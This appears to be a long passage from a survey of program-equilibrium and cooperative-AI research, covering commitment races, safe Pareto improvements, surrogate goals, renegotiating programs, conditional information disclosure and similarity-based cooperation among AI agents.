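A player who can make credible promises can usually make credible threats too. Clifton illustrates the danger with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Both get 0 if both swerve, and both get -10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets -1 and the other gets 1.

If the drivers can't coordinate, one equilibrium is for each to drive on with probability 1/10. Swerving then has an average payoff of −0.1, and so does driving on, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. They crash in 1% of games. But a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel first forces the other to swerve. Both drivers have a reason to do this as early as possible, but if they do it at the same moment, they crash for certain. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a lead researcher at CLR, called this a commitment race.

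Transparency can make such races better or worse, depending on when the players can see each other. A country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device while the rival is still building it. But throwing out a steering wheel only helps a driver if the other driver can see it happen. Clifton left open which effect is stronger and suggested studying arrangements such as the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let each other fly over their territory to monitor military activity.

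In ordinary game theory, a one-off threat often fails because carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off and could no longer change what the victim did. A victim who realises this can ignore the threat. That reasoning no longer applies if the threatener has submitted a program that will carry out the threat regardless and the victim can read the program.

Tennenholtz's folk theorem already covers outcomes of this kind, such as the lopsided deal in which player 2 cooperates only 60% of the time. The threat of defection holds player 1 to that deal, just as it holds both players to mutual cooperation.

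Clifton's agenda lists the possible downsides of the research as a subject for study. Research on commitment might make threats more common or more effective, and some historians have argued that naive uses of game theory did harm in the Cold War. The agenda also proposes ways to limit the damage from threats. For example, a player could commit to carrying out a threat only if the other side rejects a particular split of the prize. If both players calculate the same split, neither threat is carried out, but they may still fight if they use different rules for choosing it.

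### Agents that learn

By 2020 the systems that researchers could experiment with were mostly neural networks, which learn their behaviour instead of following written rules. Clifton sketches a way for two such agents to cooperate in games that last many rounds. The agents, or the people responsible for them, first agree on a welfare function, a formula that combines both players' payoffs into one number. They then compute the pair of policies that maximizes this number. Each agent follows its policy and switches to a punishment policy if it detects that the other has deviated.

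This resembles Tennenholtz's program, which also contains an agreed behaviour and a punishment. But Tennenholtz's program detects a deviation by comparing two texts, while a learning agent may have to infer one from play. In a repeated version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, an agent could start punishing when its average payoff falls clearly below the 2 per round that mutual cooperation gives. It wouldn't need to see the opponent's code or even actions.

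Cooperation can also fail when agents use different welfare functions. Suppose one pair of policies gives two agents 9 and 2, another gives them 5 each, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. Adding the payoffs favours the first pair, 11 to 10. The Nash bargaining solution multiplies the agents' gains and favours the second, 25 to 18. Agents that follow different functions may each conclude that the other has broken the agreement and start punishing it, even though both are trying to cooperate.

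Clifton compares several existing methods by how much the agents need to know about each other. In one method by Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer, an agent relies on its own rewards, and in another it also sees the opponent's actions. Jakob Foerster and colleagues' method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), assumes that each agent knows the other's policy parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Of these methods, LOLA is the closest to a program game. It also takes into account that the opponent is still learning, so what an agent does now will affect how the opponent behaves later. In an unpublished 2019 draft, Clifton had proposed his own framework for learning under full transparency.

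### Cooperative AI becomes a field

In December 2020, eleven months after Clifton's agenda, Allan Dafoe and colleagues named the wider field and set out a research programme for it in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They found relevant research in multi-agent systems, game theory, the study of collective decisions, human-machine interaction, alignment, language processing and the design of online platforms. They recommended that researchers in these areas talk to each other about cooperation specifically, and develop a common theory and vocabulary for it. Program games are at most a small part of a field defined this broadly.

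In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2023, Conitzer and Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon propose a research agenda that begins with agents who fail to cooperate even though their interests are almost the same. Their opening example is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma. In the usual story, an airline has lost two identical suitcases, and each owner claims between $2 and $100. The airline pays both owners the lower claim, plus $2 for the owner who made it and minus $2 for the other.

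If both players claim $100, one can get $101 by claiming $99. The other would then do better with $98, and so on down to $2. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that typical learning algorithms, which consider only the learner's own payoff, would converge to this kind of equilibrium. Making the agents' interests more similar doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The rest of their agenda reviews ways AI agents could cooperate in such games.

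The Cooperative AI Foundation brought many of these researchers together in its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). It has 44 authors, among them Oesterheld, Conitzer, Clifton, and Michael Dennis, who wrote the 2022 paper on institutions with Critch and Russell. Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan and Euan McLean had been summer fellows at CLR. The list also includes machine-learning researchers such as Foerster and Joel Leibo, whose experiments on social dilemmas Clifton had cited.

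The Cooperative AI Foundation also funds the training of new researchers. Its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* includes Emanuel Tewolde, a doctoral student who works with Conitzer at FOCAL. Another student, Nathaniel Sauerberg at the University of Texas, lists a doctoral fellowship from the foundation, a visit to FOCAL and a 2022 summer fellowship at CLR.

The foundation also helped fund CLR's own experiments on what makes AI models spiteful, according to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). The researchers tested whether a model trained on zero-sum games becomes spiteful in other situations. This research is very different from the work on FairBot, but it also aims to prevent conflict, since a spiteful agent may reject a deal that would benefit both sides.

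### CLR's work in 2026

CLR has since moved away from program games as such. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025 and is now a trustee. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes two lines of research. The first is on "personas" in language models, especially malevolent ones. Personas are patterns of character and motivation that training can produce. The second is on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how delegates play that leave every player at least as well off as under the original play, whatever that would have been.

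Safe Pareto improvements are the part of CLR's current work closest to Clifton's agenda. In February 2026 CLR held a workshop on how AI companies could make such improvements more likely, and in April it published a research agenda on them. CLR has also tested whether AI models would make commitments that rule out these improvements, which continues Clifton's concern with hasty commitments.

However, only one of CLR's eight summer fellows in 2026 is studying safe Pareto improvements, with Sauerberg as an outside mentor, while six are studying personas. CLR says its progress on this agenda is limited by how few people it has to work on it. Neither the 2025 review nor the 2026 update lists program equilibrium as a topic, although Oesterheld has continued to discuss it publicly and Duclaux and colleagues published their computer-checked proofs in 2026.

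### How much came from MIRI

The vocabulary is the clearest evidence that ideas passed from MIRI to CLR. Clifton takes the name "open-source game theory" from Critch's 2019 article, and cites the 2014 paper by LaVictoire and colleagues alongside Tennenholtz and Oesterheld. The agenda also draws on MIRI for another problem. An agent that reads a program often can't be certain what the program will output, even though the answer follows logically from the code. Clifton points to a theory by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI for assigning probabilities to such logical facts, but notes that it has flaws when an agent uses it to make decisions.

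Some people also connect the groups directly. Nisan Stiennon proved an early result on cooperation in 2012, during the work that led to the MIRI paper, and was a summer fellow at CLR ten years later. Clifton thanked Dennis and Krueger, two of Critch's coauthors, for comments on the agenda, and based several of its sections on writings by Oesterheld and others. The ideas also spread by word of mouth in Berkeley, where MIRI and Critch's later employer are based. Filan, who did his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, recalled that for a few years somebody would explain Löb's theorem to him every couple of weeks.

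Shared funding is weaker evidence. CLR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its donors, and Critch advises that fund and designed its system for distributing donations. That makes it more likely that the two groups knew of each other's work, but it doesn't show that either took a result from the other.

Oesterheld's program seems to owe little to MIRI's mathematics. In the abstract of his 2018 article, he builds on Tennenholtz and tit for tat and doesn't mention proofs. An abstract is too short to list every influence, though, and he told Filan that the proof-based papers were the main earlier attempts at robustness. So he shared MIRI's aim of making cooperation robust, but his method comes from simulation and repeated games and doesn't require Löb's theorem.

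This line of research predates MIRI, since CliqueBot dates from the 1980s. When MIRI announced Critch's result in 2016, it acknowledged Tennenholtz's earlier work and credited LaVictoire and his colleagues with extending it to programs that aren't identical.

Tennenholtz is also a link to multi-agent learning that is independent of MIRI. In 2003, a year before *Program Equilibrium*, he and Ronen Brafman published work on equilibria between learning algorithms, which Clifton cites as an early analysis of learning under transparency. Foerster's LOLA also belongs to multi-agent learning. Clifton's account of war and threats comes from political scientists and economists such as Fearon, Powell and Thomas Schelling.

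CLR had a further reason to be interested in agents that resemble each other. Clifton retells Hofstadter's game in which 20 people receive the same letter. Anyone who answers "C" gives each of the other 19 people $2, and anyone who answers "D" gets $5. If everybody answers "C", each person gets $38, and if everybody answers "D", each gets $5. But whatever the others answer, a person gets $5 more by answering "D". A person who expects the others to reason in the same way might still take her own "C" as evidence that they will answer "C" too. Oesterheld had written about this kind of cooperation in 2017, while at CLR, and Yudkowsky's decision theories at MIRI address similar cases.

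Program games need less controversial assumptions, because a player's choice of program has an ordinary causal effect on what the opponent's program does. Oesterheld told Filan that this makes the problem less philosophical. The player only has to decide which code to submit, whereas the question from the program's perspective is how to act when others are predicting it. He thought researchers had not fully worked out how the two questions are related.

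Filan places program equilibrium in two traditions, cooperative AI and agent foundations, the study of rational agents that MIRI pursued. This fits the evidence better than a single line of descent. MIRI contributed the proof-based programs and much of the decision theory. Critch added the bounded version and a name that CLR adopted. CLR brought a concern with conflict, but found most of its tools for studying conflict elsewhere. Academic cooperative AI had several sources of its own. Hammond and colleagues, 44 people in all, include neither Critch nor any of the six people who wrote the 2014 MIRI paper.

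These groups may overlap partly because other game theorists have shown little interest. Oesterheld thinks most of them find the setting strange because people can't read each other's source code. Filan objected that programs already trade shares and bid for advertising space. Oesterheld replied that traders have good reason to hide their algorithms, since one trader's gain is usually another's loss. In auctions, only the seller publishes the rules, and economists have long studied this one-sided transparency. Games in which both sides reveal how they decide matter mainly to people who expect AI systems to make many more decisions, and in the 2010s a large share of those people worked on AI safety.

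## Programs that renegotiate to avoid costly conflict

Tennenholtz's folk theorem leaves it to the players to agree on an outcome. If they aim at different ones, two programs that each belong to a good equilibrium can do great damage together. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give the example of two countries that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can send its army to demand the desert, or refrain and only defend its own borders. If both demand it, they go to war:

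| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 demands** | -3, -3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country 1 refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is a game of Chicken, with war in place of the crash. The punishment payoff is 0, because a country does best to refrain when the other is certain to demand the desert. By the folk theorem, a program equilibrium can give the desert to either country or have both refrain. The outcome is much worse if both programs demand the desert half the time, since war then breaks out in a quarter of games and each country averages 0. This can also be an equilibrium, because the average equals the punishment payoff.

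Suppose each country submits an exact-copy program like Tennenholtz's, but the two programs contain different deals. Each program assigns the desert to the country that submitted it and punishes a mismatch by demanding the desert. The texts don't match, so both programs demand the desert and the countries go to war.

Talking beforehand may not help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that even players who can sign any binding agreement may find none that both prefer. Tossing a coin for the desert would give each country 1 on average, but a country that thinks its rival will back down expects 2 and will refuse. A country that doesn't think so may still pretend to, hoping for a better deal.

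### Giving delegates a substitute game

Oesterheld and Conitzer look for an improvement that doesn't require the countries to predict how they would otherwise have played. They suppose that each country leaves the decision to a delegate, such as an expert commission or a program, whose judgment it trusts more than its own. Because the countries don't know what the delegates will choose, a safe Pareto improvement has to leave both no worse off, whatever the delegates would have done.

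In the full version of the game, a country can also leave its army at home and send only its leader, who either demands the desert or doesn't. Delegates would normally never choose this, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one, which gives the invader 5 and the victim -5. But if neither country brings its army, two competing demands lead only to a harmless stand-off worth 1 to each. The countries therefore tell their delegates to leave the armies at home and to treat a stand-off as if it were as bad as war.

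| Choices of the two delegates | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the delegates must use without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | -3, -3 | -3, -3 | 1, 1 |
| Only delegate 1 demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only delegate 2 demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

To the delegates, the substitute game is the original game with the actions renamed. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates ignore any action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Delegates who would have gone to war then end in a stand-off, and each country gets 1 instead of -3. In the other three rows, both countries get what they would have got in the original game. Neither country is worse off in any row, so neither has to know how likely each row is.

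The delegates must act on the payoffs in their instructions. If they used the countries' real payoffs, both would always demand the desert, because they would lose nothing in a stand-off. A country whose delegate would have won the desert outright would then get a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

Each country also needs to know that the other will leave its army at home. Each can submit a program that has its delegate play the substitute game if the other country's program does the same, and otherwise sends the army to demand the desert. A country that submits anything else gets at most 0, and every outcome of the substitute game gives it at least 0, so the two programs form an equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that program equilibria can implement every safe Pareto improvement, provided the original play gives each player at least its punishment payoff.

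The assumption that delegates play both games the same way is the weaker of the two. Thomas Schelling showed that people often coordinate by the names and associations of their options, which the payoffs leave out. A human delegate might also find it hard to fear a stand-off as much as a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should count as part of the game, but they don't work out how to include it.

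Requiring safety can also rule out an outcome that is better for both players on average. In another of their examples, the delegates might be equally likely to end at payoffs of 4 and 0 or of 0 and 4, an average of 2 each, although a different outcome would give both players 3. No safe Pareto improvement can always produce that outcome, because whichever player would have got 4 would get 1 less. The players could agree to it only if they were willing to estimate how their delegates would have played.

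### Surrogate goals

The instruction to treat a harmless stand-off like a war grew out of an earlier idea about threats, called surrogate goals. An agent adopts a surrogate goal so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

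In Baumann's post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice makes herself care a great deal about preventing the creation of a certain sphere. Bob, who wants her resources, threatens to create the sphere instead of threatening something she valued before. If Alice refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he creates a useless sphere. Alice must mind the sphere slightly more than the original harm, or Bob will have no reason to change his target.

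Baumann acknowledges that this solves only part of the problem. Alice may still give in and lose her resources, because she now really dreads the sphere. Ideally she would respond to threats exactly as she did before. If she gave in more often, she would lose more to extortion, and if she gave in less often, Bob would do better to threaten her original goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that both sides may be unsure how attractive the two targets are.

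Alice can adopt a surrogate goal without Bob changing anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory treats such cases as unilateral safe Pareto improvements, in which only one player gives its delegate new instructions. In the desert example, by contrast, both countries have to act together, because a country that disarmed alone would risk invasion.

### A program that renegotiates

Oesterheld and Conitzer's players assign no probabilities to what the delegates will do. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether such improvements also appeal to players who do assign probabilities. In their model, each player has beliefs about which program the other will submit, and picks the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong, so the two programs need not form a program equilibrium.

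In their example, two people's AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. If the assistants pick different slots, the meeting doesn't happen.

| Slots the assistants pick | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 thinks player 2's program will probably insist on slot 2, but with probability b will give way to a program whose code is just "always slot 1". Submitting that code gives player 1 an average of 3b, while accepting slot 2 guarantees 1, so insisting on slot 1 is better if b is more than 1/3. If player 2 reasons the same way about slot 2, both submit stubborn programs, they don't meet, and each gets 0.

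DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage to such programs. A renegotiating program contains an ordinary program, called its default, and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with outcomes at least as good for both players:

```
Renegotiator(opponent):
    if opponent is also a Renegotiator:
        D = outcome when the two defaults play each other
        if both replacement rules turn D into the same outcome:
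            play my part of that outcome
        otherwise:
            play my part of D
    otherwise:
        do what my default does against opponent
```

Both players could keep their stubborn defaults and add the rule "if we pick different slots, meet at slot 3". Each program reads the other's code, computes that the defaults would pick slots 1 and 2, and checks that both rules change this to slot 3. Each player then gets 1 instead of 0. If the defaults agree on slot 1 or slot 2, the rule doesn't change the result.

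The program has to recognise that its opponent is built in the same way, so it shares some of CliqueBot's fragility. Their defaults can differ completely, but their renegotiation procedures have to follow a known template. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave relaxing this requirement to later work.

Replacing a default with a Renegotiator never hurts a player, whatever it believes about its opponent's default, as long as the opponent doesn't punish it for doing so. If the two programs agree on a replacement, the result is at least as good for both players, and otherwise they act as the defaults would have. Because a Renegotiator might do no better than the default, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that players choose to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their average payoff.

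### The payoff that renegotiation guarantees

Two Renegotiators may still disagree about which improvement should replace the conflict. If player 1's rule turns a missed meeting into slot 1 and player 2's turns it into slot 2, they miss the meeting anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer had noticed this problem and suggested that a player could accept whatever improvement the other demands, since that is usually better than conflict.

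DiGiovanni and colleagues found a partial solution that requires less compliance. Their second program lists a set of acceptable replacements, and the list can depend on how the opponent's program makes its own. If the two lists overlap, a fixed selection rule picks an outcome that the players can't improve on within the overlap. The players have to use the same rule, but they have no reason to fight over it, because each can get the same results under any rule by adjusting its list.

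An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. If the players can use lotteries, the efficient outcomes here are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. The worst of these for player 1 is slot 2 and the worst for player 2 is slot 1, each giving that player a payoff of 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that secures at least this minimum for both.

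Suppose the programs would otherwise miss the meeting. Player 1 adds to its list every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1, with payoffs from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Player 2 likewise adds the outcomes from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The lists now overlap at (1, 1), so the players meet at slot 3. Neither has offered the other more than the other's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome.

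The lists must depend on the opponent because an extra offer can otherwise leave a player worse off. Suppose an opponent's program would have accepted a lottery between slot 1 and no meeting, worth 1.5 to player 1 and 0.5 to the opponent. If player 1 always lists (1, 1), the selection rule may pick that instead, and player 1 loses 0.5. With a conditional list, player 1 adds only outcomes that improve on what it would have got from this opponent, which here are those from (1.5, 1) to (3, 1).

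In the desert game with four outcomes, the guaranteed minimum is 0, a country's payoff for giving way completely. That is poor, but much better than the -3 from war. But the minimum depends on which outcomes the game contains. In the full game with unarmed leaders, invading an unarmed country is also efficient, because no other outcome gives the invader as much as 5. The minimum then falls to -5, which is worse than war, so the guarantee provides no useful protection.

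The economist Matthew Rabin studied the same minimum in 1991 for players who talk before a game. He found that talking guarantees it if the players know each other's strategies, but not if they may be mistaken about them. Renegotiating programs guarantee it even if the players may be mistaken, as long as their beliefs meet the conditions about punishment.

No higher payoff can be guaranteed in the same way, even if the programs renegotiate over many rounds and each round must improve the outcome for both players. Suppose they start at (1, 1) and have ten rounds. Each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round, so it offers as little as it can, say 0.001 per round. They finish at (1.01, 1.01), although a fair lottery between slots 1 and 2 would give them 2 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that for any margin above the minimum, however small, there are beliefs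 that satisfy all their assumptions and keep the players' payoffs within that margin. The proof covers bargaining games in which the players can't both get their best payoff. More accurate beliefs could lead to better outcomes, but the theorem doesn't assume that the players' beliefs are accurate.

### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

Players have less reason to avoid conflict when it does less harm. Without a fallback, insisting on slot 1 is better for player 1 than giving way only if the probability b that player 2 gives way is above 1/3. If two programs that both insist can fall back on slot 3, insisting gives player 1 an average of 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b. Giving way still yields 1, so insisting is better whenever b is above 0.

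This can hurt player 2, who would have got 3 if player 1 had given way but gets only 1 at slot 3. Player 2 might therefore refuse to renegotiate, to keep player 1 afraid of missing the meeting. Both then get 0 if player 1 has already raised its demands because it expected a fallback. The definition of a safe Pareto improvement doesn't rule this out, because it compares the new play with the old defaults, and the players may choose different defaults once they expect to renegotiate.

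DiGiovanni and colleagues exclude such reactions by assumption, because they consider it implausible that a player would treat a Renegotiator worse than its default when the two would behave identically towards that player. In its 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk also argues that agent A can restrict the fallback to opponents that don't bargain harder against agents who renegotiate. An opponent that bargains harder then loses the fallback, which was its reason for bargaining harder.

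The agenda also lists objections to this argument. An opponent may ignore the exact terms of A's offer and bargain harder against anyone who renegotiates. The published program with lists can also be exploited because it offers its fallback unconditionally, and the agenda concludes that it needs reworking. The published program therefore gives opponents a reason to violate an assumption that the payoff guarantee depends on.

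One possible remedy is for an agent to make the same demands whether or not its opponent agrees to renegotiate. The opponent then loses nothing by agreeing. A stricter condition is that the agent demand only what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the opponent would refuse. An agent that demands 60% of a resource from everyone, but would have demanded 50% if it had expected a refusal, meets only the weaker condition. CLR has not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary. Meeting the stricter condition would ensure that giving an AI system the ability to renegotiate doesn't make conflict more likely with systems that lack that ability.

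An opponent can rely on either condition only if it can check what the agent would have demanded in other circumstances. In a program game, it can read this in the code. CLR suggests that outside program games, it may be easier to verify that an AI system has a surrogate goal and that its owner has fully delegated the decision to it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments the players can verify after the game.

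Timing is another difficulty. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the players submit their programs simultaneously. CLR says its unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't depend on this, but it still has to check the details. If AI systems can make commitments faster than others can verify them, two systems might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of the same resource before either notices the other's commitment. A safety rule that forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it can't reach a human.

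Sauerberg and Oesterheld replace the damage from conflict with an equally large payment, so conflict stays just as bad for the players. In their version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver -9. If one driver dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The drivers first write "dare" or "swerve" on paper. If both write "dare", then instead of crashing they choose an outcome worth 6 in total and pay a total of 24 to an outsider, which leaves each with -9, as after a crash. For any other pair of answers, they get the usual payoffs.

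The outsider buys the right to this payment beforehand. If each driver dares with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. The drivers split the price, so each gets 1/3 more than before in every outcome. Daring is as risky as it was, so neither driver has a new reason to do it. The scheme requires that the drivers can pay 24 and that the outsider, who profits if both dare, can't influence them.

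Payments between the players help in many other games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. When the players first played such a game on paper, payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common and larger. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because they can shift the gains from one player to the other.

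## Programs that see only part of each other

Every program discussed so far, including the Renegotiator, receives its opponent's complete code. Real agents will rarely get that much. A company may let outsiders query its AI model without showing them the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Duclaux and colleagues point out that two agents may know little about each other except that they come from the same company or the same family of models.

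Complete code is also hard to use. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, note that a neural network that reads another network needs an input at least as large as itself, but most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. They knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks to read other networks. Full access to code also creates so many equilibria that the players may aim for different ones.

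Researchers have studied at least three weaker kinds of access. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of CLR keep the code open but let each player hide private information, such as the strength of its army. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues let each program see only a single number that measures how different the two programs are. Duclaux and colleagues give each program only a belief about which program its opponent probably is.

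### Revealing a secret on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, start with a war that both sides could avoid if one could safely prove its strength. Suppose country 1 makes a single offer to divide a territory worth 10, and the countries go to war if country 2 refuses. War reduces each country's payoff by 2. Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so its expected payoff from war is 8 − 2 = 6 if strong and 3 − 2 = 1 if weak.

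Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong. If it offers 6, country 2 accepts in either case and country 1 keeps 4. If it offers 1, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights. Country 1 then gets 9 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, an average of 7.2. So country 1 offers 1, and the countries go to war whenever country 2 is strong.

A strong country 2 could invite inspectors. Economists have shown that private information often comes out this way, because strong players prove their strength and everyone then takes silence as a sign of weakness. But suppose the inspectors would also find a weak point in country 2's defences. Country 1 would gain 1 from a sneak attack there, and country 2 would lose 3. Without an inspection, country 1 has to guess between two locations and would lose 2 by guessing wrong, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would offer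 6 and also attack, leaving country 2 with only 3, so country 2 does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

Conditional disclosure solves this. Country 2 submits a program that reveals everything only if country 1's program will offer 7 to a strong country and 1 to a weak one, and will not attack. A strong country 2 then gets 7 instead of 6, and a weak one still gets 1. Country 1 gets 3 when country 2 is strong and 9 when it is weak, for an average of 7.8 instead of 7.2.

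A weak country 2 would like to pass for a strong one, but it can't because DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that others can verify whatever a player discloses. Forges, whose 2013 theorem they extend, did not assume this, so she had to require that nobody gains by lying in equilibrium.

Their folk theorem characterizes the payoffs that equilibria can reach. Suppose all the other players pool their information, keep it from one player and act to hold that player's payoff down. In any equilibrium, the player must expect at least what it could get in that case, whatever its private information is. If the players can coordinate through a shared random signal, every feasible set of payoffs that meets this condition for all players is an equilibrium outcome.

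The proof uses devices that are much like Tennenholtz's programs and as fragile as CliqueBot. Each device discloses its information and plays its part if all the others are the expected ones. If one isn't, the rest share their information with each other and punish it.

### Simulating what others would reveal

To remove this fragility, DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the ε-grounded FairBot. Their program has two outputs, an action and a list of players to inform. In outline:

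```
to choose whom to inform:
    with probability ε:
        inform everyone
    otherwise:
        simulate the others' disclosures and actions
        if all disclose and play their part: inform everyone
        otherwise: inform those who inform me and punish

to choose an action:
    simulate the others' disclosures
    if anyone withholds information: punish
    with probability ε:
        play my part of the deal
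    otherwise:
        simulate the others' actions
        if all play their part: play mine
        otherwise: punish
```

The original ε-grounded FairBot ends the chain of simulations by cooperating outright. This program can't always do that, because its part of the deal may depend on information the others haven't disclosed yet. All the programs therefore read the same random number at each level of simulation, and the chain is certain to end once the numbers at two consecutive levels are below ε. With ε = 0.01, this takes about 10,000 levels on average, compared with 100 runs for the original program. The number of simulations also grows exponentially with depth, so a practical version would probably have to store and reuse results, as Cooper and colleagues proposed for theirs. As in Cooper and colleagues' programs, the random numbers don't reveal how deep in the chain a program is.

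These programs form only an approximate equilibrium. If u is the highest payoff in the game, a player who switches to another program can gain at most u(1/(1 − ε)² − 1), or about 2% of u for ε = 0.01. The programs also occasionally punish an opponent that would have cooperated, because they have to cut some simulations short.

A player who shows its code may give away information it wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private information in a separate module that the other side can't read. Alternatively, each AI agent could put a copy of itself into a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only the actions and disclosures the programs have chosen. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. No mediator has to make decisions, but both sides still have to trust the box.

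Neither institutions nor AI systems had this degree of transparency when DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote, and they present their result as an ideal standard. They also doubt that networks trained by different developers could interpret each other's commitments unless the developers coordinated.

### One number instead of the code

A program needs much less information if it only has to recognise programs like itself. In the model of Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, each player submits a program that receives a single number, the perceived difference between the two programs, and then acts. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might work it out themselves, for example by noticing that they both come from the same code base.

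Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, plus 1 in every outcome. Each program consists of a threshold and cooperates if the perceived difference is at most that threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each player.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, so the perceived difference never exceeds 1 and both always cooperate. The table shows what happens if player 1 lowers its threshold while player 2 stays at 1.

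| Player 1's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 70% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If player 1 lowers its threshold by 0.1, the programs also become 0.1 less alike. Player 1's cooperation falls by 20 percentage points, half because its threshold is lower and half because the perceived difference is larger. Player 2's cooperation falls by 10 points. Player 1 gains 0.2 by cooperating less but loses 0.3 because player 2 cooperates less. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because player 1 already cooperates every time and a higher threshold would only make the programs less alike. The two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium.

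The same trade-off holds at lower thresholds. Two thresholds of 0.4 are also an equilibrium, in which each player cooperates 40% of the time and gets 0.8. Any two thresholds of 0 or less are an equilibrium too, in which both players always defect. Full cooperation also depends on the kind of error. If the error is normally distributed and cooperating gives the other player exactly twice what the cooperator gives up, neither player cooperates more than half the time in any equilibrium.

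Programs that see only a single number for how much they differ can sustain the same cooperative outcomes as programs that see all of each other's code, if the measure of difference is suitable. But Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove this with an artificial measure, which equals 0 for one chosen pair of programs and 1 whenever either player deviates from that pair. It can even equal 0 for two programs that act differently and 1 for two identical copies. Such a measure allows lopsided deals, as full access does.

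More natural measures of similarity rule these deals out. The theorem requires that no program look more similar to a given program than its own copy does, that the measure treat both players alike, and that a player who wants to look different can do so whatever it plays. The game must also be symmetric and additively separable, as the Prisoner's Dilemma is. Under these conditions, an equilibrium must give both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for both. Otherwise, the player who got less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. Players can then settle on an outcome more easily, because they don't have to choose between deals that favour different sides.

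### Learning to cooperate with copies

To test whether networks would learn such equilibria, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues built a harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, since cooperating in the ordinary game takes no skill. In their version, one complicated function represents full cooperation and another represents full defection. Each player's network can produce either function or something in between, and the closer it comes to the cooperative function, the more the other player gains. Each player gets -1 if both fully cooperate and -5 if both fully defect. If one fully defects while the other fully cooperates, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets -6. The networks receive a noisy measure of how much their outputs differ on random inputs.

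In the control experiment, two randomly initialised networks took turns learning to do better against each other's current version. All 26 runs ended near mutual defection, with an average payoff of -5.26. Cooperating only with similar networks raises a network's payoff if the opponent already does the same, but a randomly initialised network almost never does.

In the other experiment, each network first learned separately to do well both against an exact copy of itself and against random networks. In all 28 runs, this produced networks that cooperated when the difference was small and moved towards defection as it grew. The networks then trained against each other as before, and 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was -2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on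 average at the end of a run.

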